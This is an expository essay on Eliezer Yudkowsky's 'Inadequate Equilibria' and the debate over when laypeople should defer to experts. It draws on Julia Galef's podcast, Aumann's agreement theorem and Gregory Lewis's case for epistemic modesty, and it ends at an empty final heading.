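# Julia Galef and Eliezer Yudkowsky on when to defer to experts

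## The book, the podcast and what is on record

Philosophers disagree about when a layperson may set aside the experts' view. In *Inadequate Equilibria*, published in November 2017, Eliezer Yudkowsky argued for doing so in many cases where some of his friends would have advised humility. On her podcast, Rationally Speaking, Julia Galef asked guests why anyone should favour their own beliefs, and whether ordinary people should weigh evidence themselves or leave that to specialists. She didn't put these questions to Yudkowsky on the show, but a defence of his argument would need to answer them.

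As a decision theorist, Yudkowsky studies what it means to choose well. He also writes about reasoning for general readers. When the book came out, he was a senior research fellow at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on the risks of advanced AI. He had already written *Rationality: From AI to Zombies*, a popular introduction to clear thinking, and *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*, a work of fan fiction. His latest book, written with Nate Soares, is *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a case against building superintelligent AI. Sam Harris interviewed them about it on his podcast in *Can We Survive AI?* (2025).

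In the preface to *Inadequate Equilibria*, part of which appears in MIRI's *Announcing “Inadequate Equilibria”* (2017), Yudkowsky describes the book's subject, which isn't AI, as "a generalized notion of efficient markets". In an efficient market, smart people should doubt that they can spot a mispriced share. Yudkowsky asks how far that doubt should extend. If someone has a clever argument that they could easily build a more profitable social network than Facebook, or come up with a new treatment for a common illness, should they distrust it as they ought to distrust a clever argument that Apple's shares are underpriced? The opening chapter sets out two ways of answering. The next three discuss why societies leave obvious improvements undone, and the last three criticize the habit of self-doubt, first in practical settings, then as a philosophical doctrine, then as a psychological condition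 with its own causes.

Galef studied statistics at Columbia University and worked as a freelance journalist. In 2012 she co-founded the Center for Applied Rationality, a nonprofit that runs workshops on reasoning, and she was its president until 2016, according to *Julia Galef*, an entry on the EA Forum. The forum is a website of the effective altruism movement, whose members try to work out how to do the most good with a given amount of money or time. Her 2016 TED talk, on why people think they're right when they're wrong, has more than four million views, according to Munk Debates' *Julia Galef*. Her book, *The Scout Mindset*, is about why some people see things clearly and others don't, and came out in 2021, four years after Yudkowsky's.

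Galef launched *Rationally Speaking* in January 2010 with the philosopher Massimo Pigliucci, who left in 2015. The podcast directory Play Podcasts lists 263 episodes, the last from 23 December 2021. Episode 197 came out three days before the book, and episode 198, with the economist Timur Kuran, followed on 11 December 2017, according to Podm8, another directory. Yudkowsky is not a guest on any episode from 198 to 263, so there is no 2018 episode in which Galef interviews him about the book. The twenty-five episodes of 2018 begin with Jessica Flanigan, on the right to take medicines without a prescription, and end with Chris Fraser, on a school of philosophers in ancient China.

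The listings for the 197 earlier episodes don't name Yudkowsky as a guest either. They give only titles and, usually, a few lines of summary, so they can't show whether he or his book came up in passing, or whether he and Galef ever talked privately or without being recorded. Yudkowsky did discuss the subject with Sam Harris on another podcast that winter. MIRI's *Sam Harris and Eliezer Yudkowsky on “AI”* (2018) is a complete transcript of that conversation, and about fourteen minutes of it fall under the heading "Inadequate equilibria", according to the timings in MIRI's list of contents.

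Yudkowsky (2017) also imagines being interviewed in *Hero Licensing*, a supplement to the book that he introduces as "a dialogue that never took place". Under the heading "Outperforming and the outside view", a stranger questions his 2010 self in a nonexistent park. This is a reasonable way to lay out an argument, but Yudkowsky chose the objections as well as the answers. Galef chose her objections with other people in mind, in several cases years before the book existed, so they are a more independent check, even though none of them is a reply to him.

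### The terms of the argument

*Modest epistemology* is Yudkowsky's name for the view that you should rarely trust your own reasoning over that of experts or the average person. Suppose a woman who bakes very good bread is thinking of opening a bakery. A friend who hasn't tasted her bread tells her that her opinion of it counts for almost nothing, because most people who open bakeries thought their bread was very good. On the modest view, the friend doesn't need to taste the bread to conclude this.

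Few people would call themselves adherents of modest epistemology, and Yudkowsky grants that the label covers a fairly diverse set of positions. His extreme example is Hal Finney, a software developer who proposed accepting the majority's opinion by default on most issues and departing from it only for good and convincing reasons. A milder example is the head of an effective altruism organisation, whom Yudkowsky doesn't name, who found it useful to assume in advance that they would be below average at half of things and wrong about half the time on questions that divide the experts. Asking for evidence doesn't make someone modest in this sense. When a friend read one of Yudkowsky's drafts and objected to a remark about economics with "How do you claim to know this?", Yudkowsky thought the question very reasonable, and the friend turned out to reject modest arguments too.

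*Deference* means adopting the view of experts or of a group because they hold it, even where your own reasoning points elsewhere. If you work out from the leaflet that half a dose of your tablets should be enough for someone of your weight, but take the full dose because the pharmacist told you to, you are deferring, even if your calculation still seems right to you. Reaching the pharmacist's figure through your own calculation is not deference.

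Deference is something a person does on a particular occasion, whereas modest epistemology is a general policy of deferring. Yudkowsky objects to the general policy but readily defers in some cases. He says that he accepts the stock market's prices for large companies as though they were his own beliefs, and that any impulse he feels to second-guess them is folly.

The other terms come from the study of forecasting. For example, a couple replacing their kitchen might allow two days to strip out the old units, a week for plumbing and wiring, a week for plaster and a week for fitting, and conclude that they'll be cooking again within four weeks. That is an *inside view*, a judgment based on the details of the case at hand. Then they ask their neighbours and learn that the last three kitchens on the street took ten, twelve and fifteen weeks. If they now expect to wait about three months, they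 have taken an *outside view*, a judgment based on how similar cases have turned out. The outside view requires no knowledge of plumbing, and it allows for problems that people leave out of their plans, such as a late delivery or a rotten floorboard.

The three kitchens are the couple's *reference class*, the set of similar cases on which an outside view is based. If the couple have already redone two bathrooms on schedule, they could use their own past projects instead and get a much more optimistic forecast. They could also use every renovation in the city, or only those by the builder they've hired. Each choice is defensible, and the outside view has no rule for choosing among them, so someone who badly wants to start in June can often find a set of cases that supports doing so.

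Using the outside view is different from deferring, though the two are easily confused because both involve looking beyond one's own chain of reasoning. A reader who commented on *In defence of epistemic modesty*, an essay in favour of the position Yudkowsky attacks, pointed out that you can decide for yourself that a case belongs to a certain reference class, and so use an outside view without deferring to anyone. The couple who went door to door were doing their own research. If they had instead called in a surveyor, who inspected the walls and said six weeks, they would have been deferring to somebody else's inside view. So an argument for taking base rates (how often things of a given kind happen) seriously isn't by itself an argument for believing what experts believe.

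### Two questions about one diet

In one of the puzzles at the start of the book, Yudkowsky's doctor tells him to eat less and exercise, while a number of educated-sounding economics bloggers recommend the Shangri-La Diet, which involves swallowing large quantities of flavourless, high-calorie food at particular times of day. The bloggers report amazing results. Yudkowsky could defer to the doctor, take an outside view and ask how other diets with enthusiastic followings have fared, or take an inside view and study the proposed mechanism. He asks whether the bloggers could really know better than his doctor, and then whether he would be able to tell if they did. These two questions can have different answers.

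Whether the bloggers could know better is part of a wider question about when a person may stop deferring to experts. The answer depends largely on how the experts work and what they stand to gain by being right. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, in *Review of “Inadequate Equilibria,” by Eliezer Yudkowsky*, takes this question to be the subject of the whole book and says it has obsessed him as much as it has Yudkowsky. Galef raised it with Pigliucci in August 2010, in an episode that Play Podcasts lists as "Deferring to Experts", and again in September 2021 with the journalist Kelsey Piper, when the evidence at issue was about COVID drugs. Yudkowsky answered it in print by describing institutions in which nobody who could fix a mistake would gain by fixing it.

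It is harder for the dieter to tell whether he has found a real institutional failure or is just overconfident, because he has to assess himself. In both cases the official advice looks wrong to him and his reasons for thinking so look good. He may have a sound theory of why doctors might overlook a cheap treatment, but someone who has fallen for a worthless one can use the same theory and be just as reassured by it. Even an accurate general account of how experts fail therefore can't settle the matter unless it includes some way of checking the person who applies it.

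Galef posed the problem most simply in a September 2015 episode with Aaronson, which Play Podcasts summarises with the question "Why should you favor your own beliefs, just because they're yours?" A year later she had Don Moore on to talk about overconfidence, according to Podm8. Yudkowsky's answer, mostly in the last chapters of the book, is to test one's judgment against results case by case, instead of trusting it less in every case. He has reason to take the danger of overconfidence seriously. In the opening chapter, which also contains the diet puzzle, he mentions that he once endorsed the writer Gary Taubes's theories about the causes of the obesity epidemic, against the mainstream, and turned out to be badly wrong.

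## When Yudkowsky thinks an outsider can know better

In *How to reason about COVID*, a September 2021 episode of Rationally Speaking, Galef talked with Vox writer Kelsey Piper about what Piper had learned from covering COVID. The episode description lists questions for discussion, including how far to trust the advice of the CDC, the main US public health agency, and what the evidence looked like for two existing drugs, fluvoxamine (a cheap antidepressant) and ivermectin (which kills parasites). The last question is whether regular people should "really try to evaluate the evidence themselves" or leave that to experts.

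Piper's own mistakes gave listeners a reason to be careful. Another question on the list was what she had been wrong about, and the page links to a "mea culpa" thread she posted on Twitter in March 2020. If someone who reads studies for a living could get things wrong, so could a listener with less time to read them. But Piper also recommended the Together Trial's website for learning about trials of possible COVID drugs, so listeners had a source besides official advice.

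Yudkowsky's book, published before the pandemic, answers the general question. He thinks outsiders should look at what an institution rewards before deciding how far to trust its experts. An outsider who thinks they have found a mistake is probably wrong if many capable people would benefit from correcting it. If nobody who could correct it would benefit from doing so, the mistake may be real and may last for decades.

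### Share prices, houses and neglected cures

In the book's opening chapter, *Inadequacy and Modesty* (2017), Yudkowsky starts from an old joke. An economist sees a $20 bill in the street, and her colleague says it can't be real, because someone would have picked it up already. Yudkowsky thinks the colleague's reasoning works in some places but not others. When he asked twenty young people whether they had ever found a $20 bill in the street, five said yes, so anyone who sees one on a quiet pavement should pick it up. But a bill that has lain for hours on the floor of Grand Central Station is probably fake or stuck to the ground, because thousands of people have had the chance to take it.

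The market for shares in large companies is like Grand Central. Trading firms hire people with physics PhDs to look for pricing errors, pay them much more if they beat the market, and find out quickly whether they did. Anyone who spots a systematic error of 1% can make a billion dollars by trading on it, which corrects the price, and nobody can stop them. The resulting prices are *efficient*, meaning that you can't predict their errors, though they may still be wrong. A price may jump tomorrow on good news, but traders have already allowed for anything you know that might make it jump. Yudkowsky makes this claim only about the prices of these shares relative to one another over the next few months. He is less sure that shares as a whole are priced correctly relative to bonds.

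You can't bet against a house as you can against a share. A pessimist can sell a share short by borrowing it, selling it, and buying it back later, at a profit if the price has dropped. Yudkowsky imagines a town with 10,000 houses for sale, 20,000 buyers who are sure that prices only go up, and 10,000 fund managers who expect them to fall. The fund managers can refuse to buy, but they can't push the price down, so the optimists bid against each other until half of them give up. Any sensible outsider can see that the houses are overpriced but can't make money from it. The book calls such a market inefficient but not *exploitable*.

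House prices in this town can stay too high but not too low, because any of the fund managers could buy a house that came up for much less than it was worth. A family looking for a home there should judge for themselves whether the asking price is too high, but they shouldn't expect to find a house that everyone else has undervalued.

In medicine, the main worry is missing cheap ways to make patients better. Yudkowsky calls part of society *adequate* at something if it has already taken the obvious, cheap opportunities to do it, and *inadequate* if large ones remain because nobody able to take them is rewarded for doing so. He gives the example of saving 10,000 lives for $100,000. A health system could waste a great deal of money and still be adequate by that standard, as long as nobody knew of an unused way to save that many lives for that price.

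Yudkowsky uses a simplified research field to explain how inadequacy arises. Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* (2017), by the psychiatrist Scott Alexander, quotes part of the model. Researchers in this field want citations, and one of them will take up any project that yields at least two per day of work. Their funders want to help patients, and will pay for any project that buys a year of healthy life for $100. Nobody in this field would study a treatment that gave a thousand healthy years per dollar but earned hardly any citations. But this is easy to fix, because it takes only one researcher who cares more about patients than about citations.

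Yudkowsky then supposes that the funders also want something other than healthy patients, such as seeing their names in the newspapers next to Stephen Hawking's. The public-spirited researcher can no longer find a funder, and a public-spirited funder who joined the field would struggle to find a researcher. Everyone is working hard and competing fiercely, but not over the treatment. A newcomer who has discovered it therefore can't expect a grant, a post or space in a journal, but may still be able to use it at home. Yudkowsky thinks outsiders should look for openings like this.

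### How a good treatment goes unused

The book's main example of inadequacy is the intravenous food given to babies born with a bowel too short to nourish them. Since 1961 the fat in that food had come from soybean oil, which appeared to damage the babies' livers. Yudkowsky quotes a trial in which 12 of 49 babies on soybean oil died and 6 needed a liver transplant. Of 42 babies who switched to fish oil after their livers were damaged, 3 died and 1 needed a transplant. In 2012 only one American hospital, Boston Children's, could provide the fish-oil version, and selling it across state lines was illegal. As of 2016 doctors could apply for an emergency permit, but only once a baby's liver had begun to fail.

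The trial was small, and a much larger one might have settled the matter. But the people who could have paid for or run one had little to gain. Whoever makes a discovery gets the credit in journals and history books, with very little left for those who confirm it with ten times as many patients. This is an example of the first of the book's three causes of inadequacy, which is that the decision makers don't benefit from deciding well.

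Another cause is that people who need information can't tell it from false information. Yudkowsky compares this to the market for used cars. A seller knows whether a car is sound, but the buyer can't trust the seller's word, so the buyer offers $8,000 for a car that would be worth $10,000 if sound. Owners of sound cars stop selling, which makes the remaining cars worse on average and buyers more suspicious. Doctors who knew about the soybean oil were like the honest seller, since people with worthless causes sound just as alarmed. On Slate Star Codex, Alexander guesses that perhaps ten thousand parents had a child with such a condition, that a tenth of them would read up on it, and that a tenth of those could tell this warning from scares about vaccines. That leaves a hundred people to petition the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the US medicines regulator.

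The cause Yudkowsky gives the most weight to is that a system can be stuck because no one can improve it alone. His simplest case is the classified-ads site Craigslist, which doesn't let buyers and sellers rate each other. Suppose someone launches a better site that does. Buyers won't go there because nothing is for sale, and sellers won't go there because there are no buyers. Everyone stays on Craigslist, though they would all be better off if they moved together. Economists call this a Nash equilibrium, meaning that each person is already doing the best they can, given what everyone else is doing. Yudkowsky thinks academic journals work in a similar way. Universities hire people who publish in famous journals, so researchers send their best work there, which keeps those journals famous even if the research they prefer is flawed.

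He admits to sorting these causes somewhat arbitrarily, and to fitting ordinary human bias in with missing information by sleight of hand. Categories this broad will fit nearly any failure, so finding one that fits isn't much evidence that an institution has failed. Aaronson doubts that most failures need such an elaborate explanation. He says that in about two-thirds of his own struggles with bureaucracies, a single person could have solved the problem without making anyone worse off and chose not to. If that is typical, someone studying incentives will miss many of the mistakes that outsiders could correctly point out.

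### The Bank of Japan and 130 light bulbs

Yudkowsky illustrates his approach with two stories about himself, both of which he describes as cherry-picked. His paper *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, about AI that improves itself, needed an estimate of how fast a fully developed economy grows. In a footnote, he wrote that he wouldn't use Japan because its monetary policy was deranged. Roughly, he thought the central bank was creating too little money. A friend he calls John asked, "How do you claim to know this?" and suggested other reasons for Japan's slump, including an ageing population, the low number of women in work and heavy regulation. John also said that macroeconomists have little data and their predictions tend to be poor.

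In reply, Yudkowsky imagines a cynical economist questioning him. The economist asks whether Yudkowsky could make money from knowing better than the Bank of Japan. Yudkowsky says he couldn't, because investors also thought the policy was bad and Japanese share prices already reflected that. The economist then asks who was passing up an easy profit. Yudkowsky answers that nobody was, because only the bank controlled the money supply and its governors earned no bonus if the economy grew. This satisfies the economist, since a costly mistake could persist under those conditions without anyone ignoring their own interests.

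Alexander illustrates the governors' position with made-up scores for how each outcome would affect their reputations. Tight money was the respectable policy, so their reputations would suffer little if it failed.

| Policy | Economy booms | Economy collapses |
|---|---|---|
| Tight money | +10 | 0 |
| Loose money | +10 | −10 |

Suppose a governor thinks tight money has a 20% chance of producing a boom, which makes it worth 2 points to him on average. Loose money with a 50% chance of a boom is worth nothing on average, because the possible gain and loss cancel out. He therefore sticks with tight money, even though loose money is two and a half times as likely to produce a boom. He would switch only if he thought loose money had more than a 60% chance of producing one.

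All this makes an error by the bank unsurprising, but Yudkowsky says that competence would have been no surprise either. He came to believe the bank was wrong by reading economists' blogs, especially Scott Sumner's. He had seen these bloggers make correct predictions before, and their reasoning made sense to him as far as he could follow it. Less than a month after his exchange with John, the bank got a new governor and, under pressure from a new prime minister, set out to double the money supply. Yudkowsky reports that the economy, which had been shrinking, then grew by 2.3%. He treats this as vindication, though others have questioned how much it proves.

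He also notes that a defender of modesty would say he was hardly a lone amateur against the experts, since Nobel laureates had criticised the bank too and earlier governments had hinted that it should print more money. One reader who commented on *Inadequacy and Modesty* added that someone who couldn't follow the economics at all might have reached the same verdict just by noticing that the critics had a good record and the bank's authority was in doubt. The reader suggested that a better test would be a case in which Yudkowsky had correctly worked out the bank's mistake with no plausible authority on his side.

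The other story is about his wife, Brienne, who had severe seasonal affective disorder, a depression that comes on in winter. In 2014 she tried the usual treatment, sitting in front of a bright lamp for an hour a day. It didn't help, but spending time in Chile, where it was summer, did. Yudkowsky reasoned that if the Sun worked and a small lamp didn't, they should try more light. He hung 65 bulbs in the living room and another 65 in her bedroom, for about $600. He estimated that this lit the flat to about 2,000 lux, a fifth of the brightness of a standard treatment lamp, but all day instead of for one short session.

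He had searched the internet first and found no study of the idea. He didn't conclude that the idea was bad, because he didn't expect researchers to gain much by trying it. A more modest person might have, reasoning that the condition is common and doctors would surely have tried something so simple. Yudkowsky later spent $6 on a second-hand collection of papers in case he had missed a study, but found none there either.

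Brienne's symptoms mostly went away in the first winter, and partly in the second, when she spent most of her time under fewer lights. This was one patient with no comparison group, and Yudkowsky wrote that he would be moderately surprised if the treatment worked reliably. But he didn't need to be confident in it to try it, because if it failed he would lose $600 and the time spent putting up the lights, and the alternative was for his wife to spend part of every year in South America.

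### What the examples support

In the book's fourth chapter, *Living in an Inadequate World*, Yudkowsky estimates how often a person can expect to outdo the experts. The economist Robin Hanson, who used to blog with Yudkowsky, separates this estimate into three claims in *Why Be Contrarian?*, his review of the book on Overcoming Bias. Up to twice in a lifetime, after years of work, a person might add substantially to what civilisation knows. About once a year, after a few weeks' research, they might put together a solution to a problem of their own that beats the standard one. Much more often, they can pick the right side in an existing dispute among experts.

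Hanson thinks few people would object to the claim about lifetime discoveries. He also accepts the claim about personal solutions, and thinks the book's account of broken institutions is a good reason to believe it. Experts have to win their professions' contests, and these may have little to do with your problem. In one of his examples, a driver with a GPS can often find a better exit than the one on the road sign, because the officials who put up signs may be trying to please residents who want less traffic. The light bulbs were also a personal solution, since Yudkowsky was trying to help one person and didn't need a journal, a grant or anybody's permission.

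In the Bank of Japan case, Yudkowsky picked a side. He says he didn't work out a better policy himself, and he compares what he did to guessing which of four runners will win a fifty-kilometre race, which is far easier than winning it. Hanson objects that broken institutions don't explain why Yudkowsky's readers should expect to guess correctly. The governors' incentives can explain how the bank might keep making a mistake for years, but they don't show that Sumner had identified it. For that, Yudkowsky had to rely on Sumner's record and on his own ability to follow the argument. The listener wondering about COVID drugs would face the same difficulty. Poor incentives to test old medicines would be a reason to look into both fluvoxamine and ivermectin, but not to prefer one of them.

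So the examples give some support to the claim about personal solutions. They give less to the claim about taking sides, for which Japan is a single success that Yudkowsky selected after the fact. Hanson suggests one way to connect broken institutions with picking sides. If eminent experts deny that their institutions have gone wrong, and most people are reluctant to contradict them, then the few who are willing to may be right more often than average. But he doesn't think this is enough, because Yudkowsky often sides with eminent experts against obscure ones. Hanson also doubts that people can judge how rational they are.

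### Where outsiders should still give way

Yudkowsky doesn't expect outsiders to beat the stock market. He thinks that with enough study he might become a decent fund manager and earn the usual return, but that an amateur who tripled his money on an internet company was lucky. Even a visible pricing error may be worth very little. During the 2016 US presidential election, the betting market PredictIt gave Hillary Clinton a 60% chance of winning, while another, Betfair, gave her 80%. Yudkowsky looked into buying on PredictIt and found that, after fees, taxes and an $850 limit on each bet, he could expect to make about $30. Without those obstacles, he says, other people would already have closed the gap.

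He is almost as discouraging about startups. He says that ninety-nine times out of a hundred, you can't make money from knowing a better way to do something. People who forget this commit what he calls the Free Energy Fallacy. They see that an industry or field does its job badly and assume they can take it over by doing the job well, when the people already in it are competing over something else.

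Hanson thinks Yudkowsky sometimes forgets it too. When people asked why MIRI should do better than universities, Yudkowsky answered that donations fund it, so its researchers don't have to chase publications. Hanson replies that if outsiders' advantage comes from being able to act directly, it shouldn't help them much with goals they can reach only through institutions.

Yudkowsky also warns against careless cynicism, saying that a person who finds a broken institution everywhere they look might as well be blind. For example, it is hard to explain the deaths from soybean oil by supposing that parents don't really care about their newborns. As he points out in *Living in an Inadequate World*, some parents drove for hours every month to get the fish-oil feed from Boston.

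In his own experience, doctors have sometimes known better than he did and sometimes not. When a girlfriend began to see lopsided blobs of colour, he feared a stroke and couldn't understand why the emergency room staff were so calm, but she was having a migraine. A dermatologist once gave him a steroid cream for dandruff, which didn't help. Eight years later he got rid of the dandruff with an antifungal shampoo he had found out about online. He concluded that he shouldn't trust his doctor on important questions without checking, and that he shouldn't trust himself either.

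He has misjudged physicists as well. After reading attacks on string theory, he suspected that theoretical physics was too unsound to predict a new kind of particle, and he bet $25 at even odds that nobody would find the Higgs boson. By then, experiments had ruled out 90% of its possible mass range. Physicists found it in the remaining 10%, and he made no more bets like that.

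## The arguments for and against deference

When Yudkowsky bet against the Higgs boson, he trusted his own guess about physics over the views of physicists. In Rationally Speaking's *Scott Aaronson on “The theorem that proves rationalists can't disagree”*, Galef and Aaronson discussed the "disconcerting question" of why you should favour your own beliefs just because they're yours. Aaronson noted in *Six announcements* that the interview covered much of the same ground as *Common Knowledge and Aumann’s Agreement Theorem*, a talk he gave in August 2015 to high-school students at a summer camp on reasoning. The talk was about a theorem that Robert Aumann proved in 1976.

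### Why perfectly rational people would agree

Aumann's theorem is that two people who start with the same *prior* must have the same opinion on a question if their opinions on it are *common knowledge*. Having the same prior means that they gave everything the same probabilities before they saw any evidence. They then have different experiences, and each revises those probabilities correctly. If the two people are Alice and Bob, their opinions are common knowledge when Alice knows Bob's opinion, Bob knows that she knows it, she knows that he knows that, and so on without end. It must also be common knowledge that both are honest and rational.

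In an example from Aaronson's talk, a stranger is equally likely to be an old man, an old woman, a young man or a young woman. Suppose the stranger is an old woman, and Alice learns only the sex and Bob only the age. Alice is certain that the stranger is a woman, while Bob thinks the chance is 50%. Once Alice tells Bob how sure she is, he'll be certain too, even though she has given him no reasons.

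The proof starts with the set of all possibilities that fit what is common knowledge between Alice and Bob. Alice's private information narrows this set to one part, and her estimate is the average over that part. If her estimate is common knowledge, it must be the same for every part her information might have picked out, so it is also the average over the whole set. The same is true of Bob's estimate, and because they share a prior, they get the same average.

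Aaronson once suspected that people would have to swap a lifetime of evidence to reach agreement, which would make the theorem useless in practice. When he tried to prove this, he instead found that the number of messages Alice and Bob need depends on how closely and how reliably they want to agree, not on how much they know.

Ideal reasoners can't predict the direction of their next disagreement, so they keep moving past each other's positions. Real arguments rarely go like this, but Aaronson has seen mathematicians argue furiously at a blackboard and, five minutes later, argue just as furiously for each other's positions. In politics, he expects at best that each side will grudgingly concede a point, as if haggling.

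An obvious explanation is that people aren't perfectly rational or honest, or don't trust each other to be. They may also have different priors. But Hanson and another economist, Tyler Cowen, argue that your prior should allow for the possibility that you had been born as the other person, in which case everything that sets you apart is just more information. Aaronson found this reply unsettling. According to Econlib (2015), similar results hold under more realistic assumptions, because they rest on the idea that other people may know things you don't.

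Even so, the theorem does little to help someone in an actual dispute decide how much to trust the other person. Econlib's example of a humble reasoner is Winston Smith in George Orwell's *1984*. Winston thinks O'Brien's mind contains his own and concludes that he himself must be mad. But O'Brien is a Thought Policeman bullying him, so Winston's humility leads him away from the truth. Cowen, in Marginal Revolution's *What to make of Robert Aumann’s “agreement theorem”?* (2018), calls Aumann's argument true but "non-operationalizable", and points out that the smartest people he knows don't live by it.

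Yudkowsky accepts the theorem and thinks its conditions sometimes hold. He and his colleague Anna Salamon once disagreed about how to teach people to ignore sunk costs, meaning money or effort they can't get back. He wanted to write a careful script for volunteers to follow, and she wanted to improvise a class and see what happened. He heard her out, still thought he was more likely to be right, and spent a couple of months on a script that failed miserably. He now hesitates to disagree with her once she has heard his reasons. An outsider who deferred to whichever of them had the better public record at the time would have backed him and made the same mistake.

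Yudkowsky thinks modest people copy the result of good reasoning without doing the reasoning. Someone who knew everything would be certain of nearly everything, but making yourself more certain doesn't make you more knowledgeable. Similarly, he doesn't think moving your opinions towards other people's makes you more rational.

### Gregory Lewis's case for modesty

Gregory Lewis, a former doctor, argued in 2017 that your own conviction should count for no more than that of an *epistemic peer*, someone as well informed and as good at reasoning on the question as you are. In his example, two peers, Adam and Beatrice, are looking at a tree. After sharing all their arguments, Adam thinks there's an 80% chance that it is an oak, and Beatrice thinks there's a 40% chance. Oliver knows nothing about trees but knows that the other two are equally good judges. He should say 60%, and if they disagreed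 about ten thousand trees, he would do better by averaging their estimates than by favouring either of them. Lewis thinks Adam should say 60% as well, since he also knows that Beatrice is as likely to be right as he is.

Adam said 80% because of the leaves, which he has seen and Oliver hasn't. If he splits the difference and then moves back up because the leaves still look convincing, he is counting them twice.

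Lewis admits that a plain average isn't always right. In an example he borrows from Hal Finney, two people each see a different one of two coins, and both coins show heads. Each reports a 50% chance that both are heads. Either would have reported zero after seeing tails, so once they hear each other's reports, they can be certain that both coins are heads, although the average of their reports is still 50%. Lewis's argument depends only on the weaker claim that Adam shouldn't favour his own view just because it's his.

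Averaging many people's guesses tends to cancel out their errors. If the errors are independent, the average of ten guesses is typically about three times closer to the truth than a single guess, and the average of a hundred is ten times closer. Experts also know more than laypeople. Lewis compares a layperson's opinion to a sundial and an expert's to an atomic clock, since someone who has read the clock learns nothing more about the time from the sundial.

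He therefore advises finding the relevant experts, believing what they agree on, and staying unsure where they're divided. For example, a student may learn in a first economics class that a minimum wage must destroy jobs, because firms won't pay workers more than they're worth. Then the student finds that a panel of 38 economists was fairly evenly split on whether it would. The economists all know the argument from the first class, so they probably know something else that the student doesn't.

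Lewis accepts that institutions can fail, but he thinks this justifies overruling experts only if a sensible outsider would do better in a reasonably large number of cases and can reliably identify them. Yudkowsky's account of bad incentives mostly supports the first condition. Lewis challenges the second by asking, "How are you better?" Political bias may distort the work of economists, but it can also distort the views of amateurs, who know less economics. Even a drug company that wants only favourable results will get them more easily if its drug works.

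Few of the philosophers who study disagreement accept a form of modesty as strong as his, so if he deferred to them, he would have to give it up. He avoids this by making an exception for beliefs about modesty itself, which he admits is inelegant.

Modest people can also mislead each other. Suppose Charlie, another peer, looks at the tree and says 40%. The average of the three original opinions is 53%. But if Beatrice has already moved to 60% out of respect for Adam, and Charlie averages her new figure with Adam's and his own, he gets 60%, because he counted part of Adam's opinion twice. One reader of Lewis's essay simulated a crowd whose members guess a cow's weight in turn, each combining their own observation with the average of the guesses so far. The more they relied on the average, the longer the crowd took to find the true weight.

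Lewis's remedy is to keep two estimates, what the evidence suggests to you and what you believe after allowing for everyone else's views, and to tell other people the first. He quotes Scott Sumner, one of the bloggers who convinced Yudkowsky that the Bank of Japan was wrong. Sumner argues for his own theories, but says that if he were dictator he ought to carry out the consensus policy instead. Sumner therefore put less trust in his own judgment than Yudkowsky's argument seems to require.

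### Cranks, Christmas shopping and status

Yudkowsky expects to reason better than people who haven't studied probability and bias as he has. The usual objection is that any crank could say the same. He replies that no rule of reasoning can stop a crank from misusing it, just as programmers say that nobody will ever invent a language in which it is hard to write bad code. Cranks will ignore a rule that tells them to be modest, so it will mostly hold back conscientious people, including those who are right.

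He also thinks the rule leads to absurd conclusions. Suppose people are dreaming a third of the time they think they're awake. Dreamers find their experiences convincing, so a strict rule against relying on such details would oblige you to think there's a one in three chance you're asleep now. Clearly you have better evidence than that. But being awake is much easier to recognise than being a good judge of monetary policy. Lewis also allows evidence about yourself, since he gives more weight to people who know more or reason better, but he thinks most people have little evidence that they are among them.

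Yudkowsky once asked an advocate of modesty why he didn't believe in God when most people do. "Just no," the man replied. Yudkowsky wanted to know why he himself couldn't say "just no" to the experts on quantum mechanics. Lewis answers more carefully, giving God's existence a probability of about 10% because believers don't reach their views independently and better-informed people tend to be atheists. But to reach that figure, he has to judge whose opinions count.

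At a 2018 effective altruism conference, Lewis and Oliver Habryka, who was more sceptical of modesty, publicly discussed how to choose which experts to defer to. Lewis pointed out that most philosophers are atheists but most philosophers of religion believe in God, perhaps because religious people are more likely to choose that subject. He warned that people can include some experts and leave out others until they get the answer they want. He still thought that choosing experts carefully would usually work better than relying on your own judgement.

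Outside views have a similar weakness, which Yudkowsky calls "reference class tennis", where each side insists on its own set of comparisons. He still accepts some outside views, and cites a 2002 study in which Buehler, Griffin and Ross asked people when they would finish their Christmas shopping. Those who first described where, when and how they would shop expected to finish more than a week before Christmas, and the others expected to finish four days before. On average, both groups finished three days before. Similarly, students who expected to hand in work ten days early finished one day early, which is when they said they usually finished.

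Yudkowsky concedes that the outside view beats the inside view for tasks like these, where one case is much like the next and people tend to be too optimistic. But he thinks people also apply it where it doesn't belong. He talked to the founder of a startup whose product he disguises as "Snowshoes". The founder assumed that his company couldn't outgrow the average firm selling "Flippers", a related product. Yudkowsky told him that customers would use the two products quite differently, so the founder should estimate how many people would benefit from Snowshoes. We can't tell from the shopping study which of them was right.

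Yudkowsky suspects people find modesty attractive partly for emotional reasons. Some are so afraid of failing in public that they won't try things they could easily test. He mentions someone who liked physics but was training as a nurse because nursing felt safe. Others feel a person needs a certain standing before attempting anything important, and resent those who try without it. He calls this *status regulation* and says he doesn't feel it himself. His evidence is that people often accuse the ambitious of overconfidence but rarely accuse anyone of underconfidence, though both are errors.

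He is wary of this argument, and left it until after his other objections because an idea can be right even if people hold it for bad reasons. His evidence also comes largely from people who sought him out. He says he spends about 90% of his time in person telling people to be less underconfident, but he finds that internet commenters are often overconfident. One reader replied that if half of all people are 90% sure something is true and the other half are 90% sure it's false, they must be overconfident on average. Employers and investors also reward confidence, which gives many people a reason to show too much of it.

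### How much a disagreement should move you

An invented example illustrates the disagreement between Lewis and Yudkowsky. Suppose you and an expert are equally reliable, as in Lewis's case of two peers. You each judge whether 100 claims are true, each of you is right 80% of the time, and your mistakes are independent. You would disagree on about 32 claims, and each be right on about 16 of those. So when the expert contradicts you, your chance of being right falls from 80% to 50%.

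Now suppose the expert rejects every claim, true or false, because doing so helps the expert's career. You will accept 50 claims and be right about 40 of them. The expert's disagreement is not evidence against them, so you can remain 80% confident in each. Yudkowsky thinks some institutions come close to this.

But you may have overrated yourself. If you're right only 60% of the time and the expert really is right 80% of the time, you'll disagree on about 44 of every 100 claims and be right on about 12 of those. So you have about a 27% chance of being right when you disagree.

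| Your accuracy | The expert | Your chance of being right when you disagree |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | Right 80% of the time | 50% |
| 80% | Gives the same verdict whatever the truth | 80% |
| 60% | Right 80% of the time | 27% |

To know which row you're in, you need to know how accurate both of you are.

### Whether you can tell that you're the better judge

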